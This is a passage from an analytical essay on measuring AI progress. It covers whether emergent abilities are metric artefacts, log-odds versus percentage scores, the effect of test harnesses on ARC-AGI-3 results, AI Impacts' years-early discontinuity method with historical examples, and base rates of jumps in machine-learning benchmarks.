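The best-known challenge came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They proposed that per-token errors fall smoothly as models grow, and that researchers create the apparent jumps by using all-or-nothing scores. Their mathematical model is the token example above, with per-token accuracy rising smoothly with size. It treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they admit isn't really true, but its curves look much like the published ones.

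They tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on long answers jumped. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance on the all-or-nothing score. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a chart of these four models could not have shown whether the rise between those two was sudden.

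Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-bench, where at most 5 of 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a separate hand-made list of emergent abilities, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability.

This 92% is the share of claimed cases that used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that all of those cases disappear under a different metric. The figure would mean less if most BIG-bench results used those two metrics anyway, but the researchers point out that many tasks were scored on several metrics and that the other metrics didn't show emergence. They could rescore only the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. The jumps they examined in those models vanished when they switched from the multiple-choice grade to the Brier score,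 which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities.

They also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

Their paper argues that anyone who searches enough curves for jumps will probably find a few dramatic ones by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, which gives some 88,000 combinations to search.

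The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues argue only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

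Some jumps seem to remain even with a better metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted performance against training loss instead of model size.

On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On each of the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

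Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this doesn't count, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option exam in which each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on A gets a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that always puts 25% on each letter gets 0.75. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with LaMDA. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uninformed guessing on the four tasks, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier scores.

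Loss on the correct answer can also mislead, because it can fall while a model assigns more probability to every option, including the wrong ones. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked the probabilities of both right and wrong options. On six tasks where performance improved suddenly, these probabilities began to diverge in the two largest models only when perplexity on general text fell below about 8, which was also when accuracy began to rise sharply. A good continuous score for a multiple-choice test should therefore measure the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong options.

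Du and colleagues found more of a bend in the curve than a leap. Performance is flat until the loss falls to 2.2 and then "gradually climbs". This fits reasonably well with Schaeffer's findings. All-or-nothing scoring makes many jumps look much sharper than they are, but on some tasks models do make no progress for a long time and then start to improve. In both cases, anyone extrapolating from the flat part would fail to predict the improvement.

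The value of 2.2 is meaningful only for models trained on that text, split into tokens in that way. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets, both exams. According to the 2025 survey, performance on other tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, jumps even on continuous metrics.

### Luck in training

More recent work suggests that part of the abruptness comes from chance. A network starts training with random numbers, and the data usually comes in random order. Researchers set both with a number called a seed. Most studies of scale train one model of each size, so their results don't show whether a different seed would have given a different result.

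Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either did well or failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose fairly gradually as the models got bigger, but a chart of one model per size could show a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

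To see why, suppose a successful run scores 80 and a failed one scores 5, and the chance of success is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. The average score rises steadily from 27.5 to 42.5 to 57.5. But if a laboratory trains one model of each size, there is a 49% chance that the small one fails and the large one succeeds, in which case the score leaps 75 points in a single step.

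The two groups didn't disappear when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score. In a test closer to real language models, they took the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, replaced part of its last layers with random numbers and trained it further. They did this 80 times. When 10% of the new training text was MMLU questions, one group of models scored near 0% because they couldn't answer in the right format, and the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of losses across runs also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). With a version three times as large, all the runs scored around chance or better.

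These results make it harder to attribute every jump to a bad metric, though the leap on MMLU came partly from models learning to answer with a letter. Zhao and colleagues overstate what the earlier critique left unexplained. They cite Schaeffer's paper as finding that 8% of the abrupt BIG-bench cases remain emergent, but that figure seems to be what is left after subtracting the 92%, which only counted the metrics used. It is also uncertain how much luck matters for the largest models, because nobody trains a frontier model 80 times and the biggest models in these experiments were often the most consistent.

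*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. This is evidence of a real reorganisation inside small models, but it does not show that a useful ability appeared suddenly.

Researchers still disagree about how sudden emergent abilities are. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, describes these abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scale but notes the disagreement. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that a claim of emergence holds up when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. Changing the metric is the easiest of these checks, and it often requires no new experiments.

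### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

A percentage score has to flatten out near 0% and 100%, so a few points can mean much more there than in the middle. Analysts often correct for this by converting the score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. Going from 1% to 10% therefore adds 2.4, while going from 45% to 54%, also 9 points, adds less than 0.4.

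ARC-AGI-3 shows how much difference this makes. It is a benchmark of small visual games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software.

| Period | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
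|---|---|---|
| March to July | 29.7 | 4.5 |
| July to September | 32.5 | 1.4 |

In percentage points the rises are about equal. In log-odds, the rise from March to July is more than three times as big.

The score took about four months to rise from 0.50% to 30.16%, and about six more weeks to reach 62.7%. Progress roughly tripled in percentage points per month but hardly changed in log-odds per month, so whether it appears to have accelerated depends on the scale.

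A good argument for using log-odds here is that, in the formula Ho and colleagues use for the ECI, the log-odds of a model's expected score rise linearly with its capability. If ARC-AGI-3 scores follow the same pattern, most of the progress happened before July.

But small changes in a very low score change its log-odds a lot. The foundation's original paper gave the best score in March as 0.37%, and a revision in April raised it to 0.50%, based on a different model's result. That 0.13-point increase raises the log-odds by 0.3, more than a fifth of the rise from July to September.

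An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few actions a system takes to complete each level, so it isn't the share of games solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, explains that the score for a completed level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%. A system that halves its actions from 80 to 40 to 20 to 10 would score 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%, so most of the gain in points comes from the last halving, even though each one doubles efficiency.

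Later levels also count for more. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing these games, says that level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a six-level game, a system that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as a human and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. A system that finishes all six but needs 1.87 times as many actions as a human gets the same score. A rise to about 30% could therefore come from completing more levels, using fewer actions, or both. Reporting the number of completed levels and the number of actions separately would help show which.

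Guessing and faulty questions also leave scores less room to rise than they seem to have. On MMLU, the rise from GPT-4's 86.4% to GPT-4.1's 90.2% is a gain of 0.37 in ordinary log-odds. The gain becomes 0.92 if we treat the 25% expected from guessing as zero and the 93% limit set by faulty questions as full marks. The size of a jump near a ceiling therefore depends heavily on where the analyst places the ceiling.

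### One model, two test harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in two runs that used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness, used for the 62.7% run, lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, used for the 99.9% run, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

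The two scores differ by 37 percentage points, or 6.4 in log-odds. By either measure, changing the harness made a bigger difference than all the progress from July to September.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to none. With the standard harness and maximum reasoning, it scored 34 points lower.

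Many people compared the 99.9% that Astra scored with a custom adapter to the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored with the standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison without saying that Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain of 3.0 in log-odds. The mixed comparison exaggerates the gain to 9.4. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) avoided the problem by putting both of Astra's results in the headline.

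OpenAI had pointed out the effect of the harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings preserve reasoning and compress long conversations, much as the adapter does. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels with the settings on.

The 99.9% is a real result. People who use Astra through OpenAI's software may well have these features, so the adapter could be a better guide to what they can do with it. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. An analyst shouldn't add the adapter's 99.9% to a trend line built from standard-harness scores.

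Scores also depend on which games are used. *Schema* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for tests the organisers run, and 55 private ones for a competition. Astra's two scores are from the semi-private set. Outside researchers generally have only the public games, so their results don't belong on the same line as Astra's either.

### Which score to use

Percentage points are fine for comparing systems on one test when the scores are in the middle of the range, roughly 20% to 80%. They are easy to understand and don't require a theory of how the test works. Near 0% or 100%, they make large improvements look small. Scores that stay at 0% may mean that models are learning nothing, or that they are improving steadily on a test that gives no partial credit.

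Log-odds are better for a series that starts near the floor or ends near the ceiling. The test needs enough questions to measure extreme scores precisely, because on a 100-question test, getting 2 right instead of 1 adds 0.7 to the log-odds. The analyst should correct for guessing and for faulty questions, and can't use log-odds for a score of exactly 0% or 100%. A large rise in log-odds may also have no practical importance. A model that goes from 0.01% to 1% gains 4.6 but still fails 99 times out of 100.

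Loss is useful for checking whether a developer's underlying models are improving faster than before, because it can register progress long before task scores change. OpenAI has published a loss curve for its own models and proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry, but it acknowledges several problems. Companies use different test texts, so their figures aren't comparable. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, which has greatly increased what models can do.

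Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. A given fall in loss could therefore be a big advance or a modest one. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 closes half the remaining gap if the lowest possible loss is 0.70, but only a tenth of it if the lowest is 0.30.

For general progress over several years, a composite index such as the ECI is usually the best choice. It outlasts individual benchmarks, and averages are easier to predict than single tasks. It also tracks METR's time horizon better than most single benchmarks do. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, against 0.85 for the index. But a composite can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a 60-point jump on one adds only 1.5 points. Ho and colleagues also think the ECI probably overestimates the difficulty of very new, hard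 tests, because most models that have taken them are still on the flat part of the curve.

When a decision depends on whether an AI system passes a practical threshold, the right score is all-or-nothing. For example, if a company wants to know whether a system can complete a cyberattack from start to finish, learning that it completes 90% of the steps on average doesn't answer the question. A sudden rise in the all-or-nothing score can be a real increase in danger, even if every underlying skill improved smoothly.

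The threshold should match how people will use the system. In the token example, the weakest model gets a whole answer right about 1% of the time. Someone who can try 100 times and recognise a correct answer has a 69% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. This model would score near zero on a test that allows one attempt, but that person might find it quite capable.

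A threshold score also gives little warning of a jump, so it helps to track a continuous score as well. At 0.90 accuracy per token, the model in the token example has a 12% success rate, which may look too low to worry about. An analyst who also knows the per-token accuracy can calculate that the success rate would rise to 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99, and can start preparing before the jump appears.

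## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. This makes it possible to compare gains in different units, such as 20 points on a benchmark and a bridge 500 metres longer than the last one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, used this method to count big jumps in the history of technology. Google DeepMind's safety researchers relied on that count when they argued that large discontinuities are rare.

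### The calculation

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new version now reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the new version came 95 years early. This is AI Impacts' own example, and the formula behind it is:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

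This year's result was 190 units above the 610 that the trend predicted. At the trend's rate of 2 units a year, that residual equals 95 years of earlier progress.

If the trend is exponential, the analyst counts doublings instead of units:

discontinuity = log₂(new value / last value) × doubling time − years elapsed

For example, if a quantity has been doubling every 10 years and then goes from 100 to 1,600 in 5 years, it has doubled four times. At the earlier rate, that would have taken 40 years, so the quantity reached that level 35 years early.

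Before using either formula, the analyst has to choose a metric, collect the record values, and decide the trend's shape and how far back it goes. AI Impacts (2019) calculates the past rate from the first and last points of the chosen stretch, not from a line of best fit. Its researchers reconsider the trend at every new data point. After several fast years, they may decide that a faster trend has begun and then judge later results against the faster rate.

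Progress that only catches up with the earlier trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing improves for a hundred years and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the formula gives zero. The formula also fails for anything that starts from nothing, because the past rate is zero and the jump is infinitely many years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) sets such cases aside, giving the example of the first scooter of a particular brand. A benchmark on which every earlier model scored 0% has the same problem.

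### Thresholds and robustness

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least 10 years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least 100. A researcher then judges, without a formula, whether it is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. A short or noisy trend has a wider range of plausible continuations, so a jump has to be bigger to stand out.

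Two Egyptian pyramids show how the judgement works. Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, describes them in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The height of the tallest structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Grace counts that as a large, robust discontinuity. The next pyramid, at Meidum, was also a large discontinuity by the formula, but she judged it not robust because after Djoser nobody could say what the trend was.

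Most of the jumps fail this test. Of the 63 events that produced a discontinuity of more than ten years, 10 produced a large robust one and 5 produced a smaller robust one. The other 48 departed from trends that were unclear to begin with.

### What the survey found

The survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. (Grace's post mentions 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary.)

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and robust |
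|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can affect several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads.

The 32% refers to whole trends, some of which cover thousands of years, so it isn't the chance that the next record will be a jump. For that, AI Impacts gives two other averages: 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities, and a trend had 0.001 of them per year. These rates give very different answers in a fast-moving field. If a benchmark gets ten new data points a year, the yearly rate implies a 0.1% chance of a large robust discontinuity in the next year, while the rate per data point implies about 13%.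 We can't tell from the survey which rate is right for AI, because new points in its trends typically came much further apart.

The kind of metric also matters. The survey separates product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of product performance, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day, which come closer to the purpose of the work. The 16 trends in features had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, while the 6 trends in performance had 2, neither of them large. This fits Paul Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where many people are trying to improve the thing being measured. Six trends aren't much evidence, though, and Grace warns that jumps may be easier to spot in some kinds of metric than in others. Still, a benchmark on which several AI companies compete seems closer to a measure of performance, so 32% is probably too high for it.

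Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. About 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a clear jump makes it more likely that the rate of progress has changed too.

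### Atomic bombs and telegraph cables

Nuclear weapons are among the survey's biggest robust jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gets about 7,000 years. The result is still over 3,000 years with a linear trend or without the earliest gunpowder.

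The jump disappears if we measure it by cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The same energy from the nuclear bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 if we count only the cost of building one more bomb, and $111,000 if we include the cost of developing them. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper at first. They greatly increased the explosive energy an aircraft could carry, even if they were possibly no advance for anyone limited by money.

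Telegraphy shows the same sensitivity. Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend for a 140-character message. But at that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed within weeks. A better one in 1866 was so much faster that it was 1,335 years ahead of the trend, even when the trend included the first cable.

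Some of these jumps came from steady progress that didn't register until it passed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were around four times as fast as the liners. In the survey's figures for military payloads, the 1919 crossing came 351 years early. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, which came about 500 years early. A rocket has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

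Like the all-or-nothing scores in the previous section, the record for crossing the Atlantic gives no credit to a plane that flies 1,500 miles of a 1,600-mile crossing. A jump equal to hundreds of years of earlier progress can therefore be unsurprising to someone who was tracking the right components.

### Chess programs and AlexNet

The survey includes only two trends in AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another. The best rating rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. This period includes 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but the only jump that stands out came in 2008 and was worth about four years. (An earlier AI Impacts page dates it to 2007 and puts it at a little over five.)

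Even that small jump was partly an artefact of faster hardware, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time as a much stronger program took the lead. A similar doubt applies to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. According to Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, its largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. On equal hardware, its lead over those programs would have been much smaller. The years-early formula can't separate better methods from more spending, so an analyst who wants to tell them apart has to compare programs on the same hardware.

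AlexNet is the more important case, because it persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. It entered the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, and got 16.4% of them wrong. No other team had an error rate below 25% in the three years of the contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was 3 years early measured by the error rate, 4 by its logarithm, and 6 by 1 divided by the error rate.

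All three numbers depend on only two earlier contests, so the "past rate" is just the difference between two scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2%, and the three-year result implies that the best in 2011 was about 25.8%, so the past rate was 2.4 points a year. AlexNet would have been more than 6 years early if the 2011 winner had done one point worse, and 1.5 years early if that winner had done one point better.

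AlexNet could also hardly have reached the ten-year threshold on the plain error rate. That rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so even a program that labelled every photograph correctly would have been just under ten years early. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 10% to reach the threshold. The survey's verdict is therefore correct by its own definition, but it is poor evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary step. Grace herself says that two trends aren't very many to judge AI by.

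### A curve that removes the jumps

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve we expect growth to follow, and warships are the clearest example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest battleships between 1637 and 1876. If we expect growth to be linear at first and then exponential, there were 11 discontinuities of over ten years in tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 6 in weight. The biggest was HMS Warrior in 1860, which had one of the first iron hulls. Its tonnage was 47% above the previous year's record and came 77 years earlier than the curve predicted.

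But the tonnage figures also fit a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper until it becomes vertical. No warship was more than ten years ahead of that curve, and Warrior was nine years ahead.

The hyperbola fits the old data well, but it reaches infinity in about 1869. It therefore predicts ships of every possible size by that year, so no ship can be ahead of the trend by more than the years remaining until then. The SS Great Eastern, a civilian ship launched in 1858, was about six times as large as any other ship afloat. Its tonnage came 416 years early against the exponential trend for warships, but only 11 years early against the hyperbola, the maximum for a ship of any size launched that year.

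After the Great Eastern, no one built a longer ship for about forty years. The hyperbola made the Great Eastern look nearly normal, but it would have predicted the next decade very badly. A curve that accelerates fast enough can make almost any jump look normal, so we should check that its predictions are believable as well as how well it fits the past.

Other trends have the same problem. Land speed records show no discontinuities of more than ten years if we fit one straight line to their whole history, but four if we divide the history and fit a line to each part. Nuño Sempere looked at the time people needed to travel round the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the first trip by plane, in 1931, is 11 or 40.5 years early, depending on the estimate. A model that was only one year off for the first cosmonaut's orbit would soon have predicted negative travel times.

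It is best to choose the curve before the new result arrives. Someone judging a jump afterwards can at least report the answer for two or three reasonable curves, as AI Impacts did for AlexNet. The choice of curve doesn't matter much if the answers are 3, 4 and 6 years, but it mostly determines the result if they are 11 and 416 years.

### Trends chosen because they looked jumpy

AI Impacts was explicitly looking for jumps and wasn't trying to pick typical trends. It collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then chose which areas to study and which metrics to use. It therefore describes its results as a "loose upper bound" on how common discontinuities are in similar trends.

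An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends, or 5%, contain a large jump. People suggest 60% of the trends with jumps, because these make good stories, and 7% of the rest. The researchers then have 30 trends with jumps and about 67 without, so 31% of their sample contains a jump. This is almost the same as the survey's 32%, even though the true rate in the example is 5%. We don't know what share of each kind of trend people actually suggested, so we can't calculate the true rate from the 32%.

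The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they studied some trends for only part of their history. Grace says the work left her thinking discontinuities were more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many where it wasn't looking for them. In 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of over ten years and called the base rate extremely low.

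The data also contains errors. In January 2023 AI Impacts added a note to its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) saying that the page had uncorrected errors, but that these probably didn't affect its conclusion that progress was smooth. Grace expected many small mistakes in the survey, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten large robust events gained or lost more than three.

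### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem with a separate survey. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether it had a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

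This isn't directly comparable with the 32%, because Sempere didn't measure anything in years. He guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust discontinuity, which would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. That is only a rough estimate, but it is much lower than 32%, as we would expect if selection had inflated the older figure. Sempere thought the robustness test was too strict, because it excluded the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

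His yearly rate depends heavily on the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and started no earlier than 1750, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year. Both figures cover only technologies that had a big discontinuity. For AI, he suggested a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point, but said he hadn't reached this number in a principled way.

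A member of the AI Impacts team objected that Sempere's categories ranged from broad ones, such as robotics, to narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad category contains more technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump. For example, if each of 20 technologies has a 2% chance of a big discontinuity, there is a 33% chance of at least one among them. The share of categories with a jump could therefore be far higher than the share of single technologies with one.

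Sempere went back to his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad categories (29% versus 10%). This is some evidence against the objection, at least for big discontinuities, but there were only 12 of those in total.

The two surveys had eight cases in common, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of them (38%), all large and robust. That is slightly higher than the one-third rate Sempere had assumed. He pointed out that with only eight cases, finding two or three discontinuities would be unremarkable if the true rate were 32%.

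The same AI Impacts researcher thought it might be reasonable to treat AI as a broad category, which would justify a higher base rate. But many jumps in a broad field don't matter for safety. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be welcome, while one in predicting geopolitics might not be. An analyst therefore has to say whether the base rate is for a jump anywhere in AI or in one particular ability.

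Another critic thought the exercise was nearly useless because, with enough hindsight and archival research, someone can find a smooth curve behind almost anything. This critic thought it would be better to ask whether the change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere answered that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. For example, radar went through several gradually improving versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast, and he noted that it made German submarines much less effective.

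### Why ten years is the wrong threshold for AI

A ten-year jump takes a far larger improvement in a fast field than in a slow one, where even a tiny improvement is enough. The table shows how far a result must exceed the trend's prediction to count as ten years early. I calculated the growth rates for explosives and warships from the figures above, so they are approximate.

| Trend | Doubling time | Result needed, compared with the prediction |
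|---|---|---|
| Explosives before 1945 | 500 years | 1.4% higher |
| Warship tonnage around 1860 | 140 years | 5% higher |
| METR's time horizon, older estimate | 7 months | 145,000 times higher |
| METR's time horizon, faster estimate | 4 months | 1.1 billion times higher |

Suppose the trend predicts a time horizon of 12 hours. Even with the slower doubling time, a model would have to complete tasks that take a person nearly 900 years of full-time work to be ten years early, and no one could build a test for that. A time horizon ten times the prediction would be astonishing, but it would be less than two years early.

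Most AI measures also have too little history. METR's series goes back to 2019, so a ten-year jump would represent more progress than the entire series. Percentage scores are also capped at 100%, which limits how large a jump they can show, as AlexNet's example illustrates. Finding no ten-year discontinuities in AI is therefore very weak evidence that there were no surprising jumps.

A flat start can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark goes from 1.0% to 1.1% in its first year and reaches 5.1% in the next. At the first year's rate of 0.1 points a year, the 4-point gain would have taken 40 years, so the result is 39 years early. In log-odds it is still about 15 years early. Yet models have only begun to answer a few questions on a very hard test. The past rate is so small, and comes from so little data, that dividing by it produces a meaningless number.

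### Months, doublings and the usual error

The formula works in months too. Claude Opus 4.6 was two months early, based on a doubling time of four months for time horizons. Analysts can also convert points on the ECI into months. HMS Warrior's 47% jump in tonnage equaled 77 years of earlier progress in tonnage, but a 47% jump in time horizon would equal only about two months of progress at the four-month doubling time.

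Reporting the jump's size in the metric's own units is also useful, because the number of months depends on the assumed rate of progress. For a time horizon, the natural unit is the doubling. Half a doubling is two months of progress if the doubling time is four months, but three and a half months if it is seven.

Neither unit shows whether the jump is unusual, but an analyst can judge this by comparing the jump with how far earlier results were from the trend's predictions. Suppose the last five releases were 1 month early, 2 months late, exactly on time, 2 months early and 1 month late. The standard deviation of these differences is about 1.6 months. A new model that is 2 months early is 1.3 standard deviations ahead of the trend, which is not unusual. One that is 8 months early is 5 standard deviations ahead and needs an explanation.

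This serves the same purpose as AI Impacts' robustness test but relies less on judgement, because the same jump automatically counts as less remarkable when the trend is noisy. The predictions should come from data available before each release. If the analyst fits one line to all the results, including the new one, the line will shift towards the jump and make it look smaller. Five earlier results give only a rough estimate of the spread, so it would be a mistake to convert "5 standard deviations" into a precise probability.

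Months are also the most useful unit for someone planning safeguards, because a jump equal to three months of earlier progress leaves three months less to build them.

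## Counting jumps in machine-learning benchmarks

AI Impacts' survey included only two AI trends, which is too few for a base rate. Other researchers looked for jumps across hundreds of machine-learning benchmarks. One analysis suggests that about 2% of record improvements are unusually large, and another that 22% of benchmark histories contain a sudden burst. These figures are closer than they look because a single history can contain many improvements.

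### From video games to benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, started with speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. Speedrunners break records far more often than AI researchers do, and public leaderboards keep the full history. Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories and found that successive improvements shrink in a regular way. The tenth improvement is typically about a ninth as big as the first, in relative terms.

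They then applied a similar model to AI. From Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, they took 435 benchmarks scored between 0% and 100%, with 1,552 record improvements. They converted the scores to log-odds and fitted this model:

log(size of improvement) = α + β × log(t) + ε

Here t is 1 for a benchmark's first improvement, 2 for its second, and so on. α sets the size of the first improvement and varies between benchmarks, β determines how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is random scatter. The fitted averages were −1.545 for α and −0.573 for β. The median first improvement is therefore about 0.21 in log-odds, and the median tenth improvement about 0.057. A typical tenth improvement would raise a record of 80% to 80.9%, and one ten times as large would raise it to 87.6%.

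Improvements vary widely around the median because ε has a standard deviation of about 1. An improvement one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times the median, and the top of the 95% range is about 54 times the bottom.

### Once in fifty improvements

Erdil and Sevilla conclude that about one in every 50 improvements should be ten times larger than recent ones. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, which summarises the paper, gives the same figure. If that figure is right, the 1,552 improvements would include about 31 jumps of this size.

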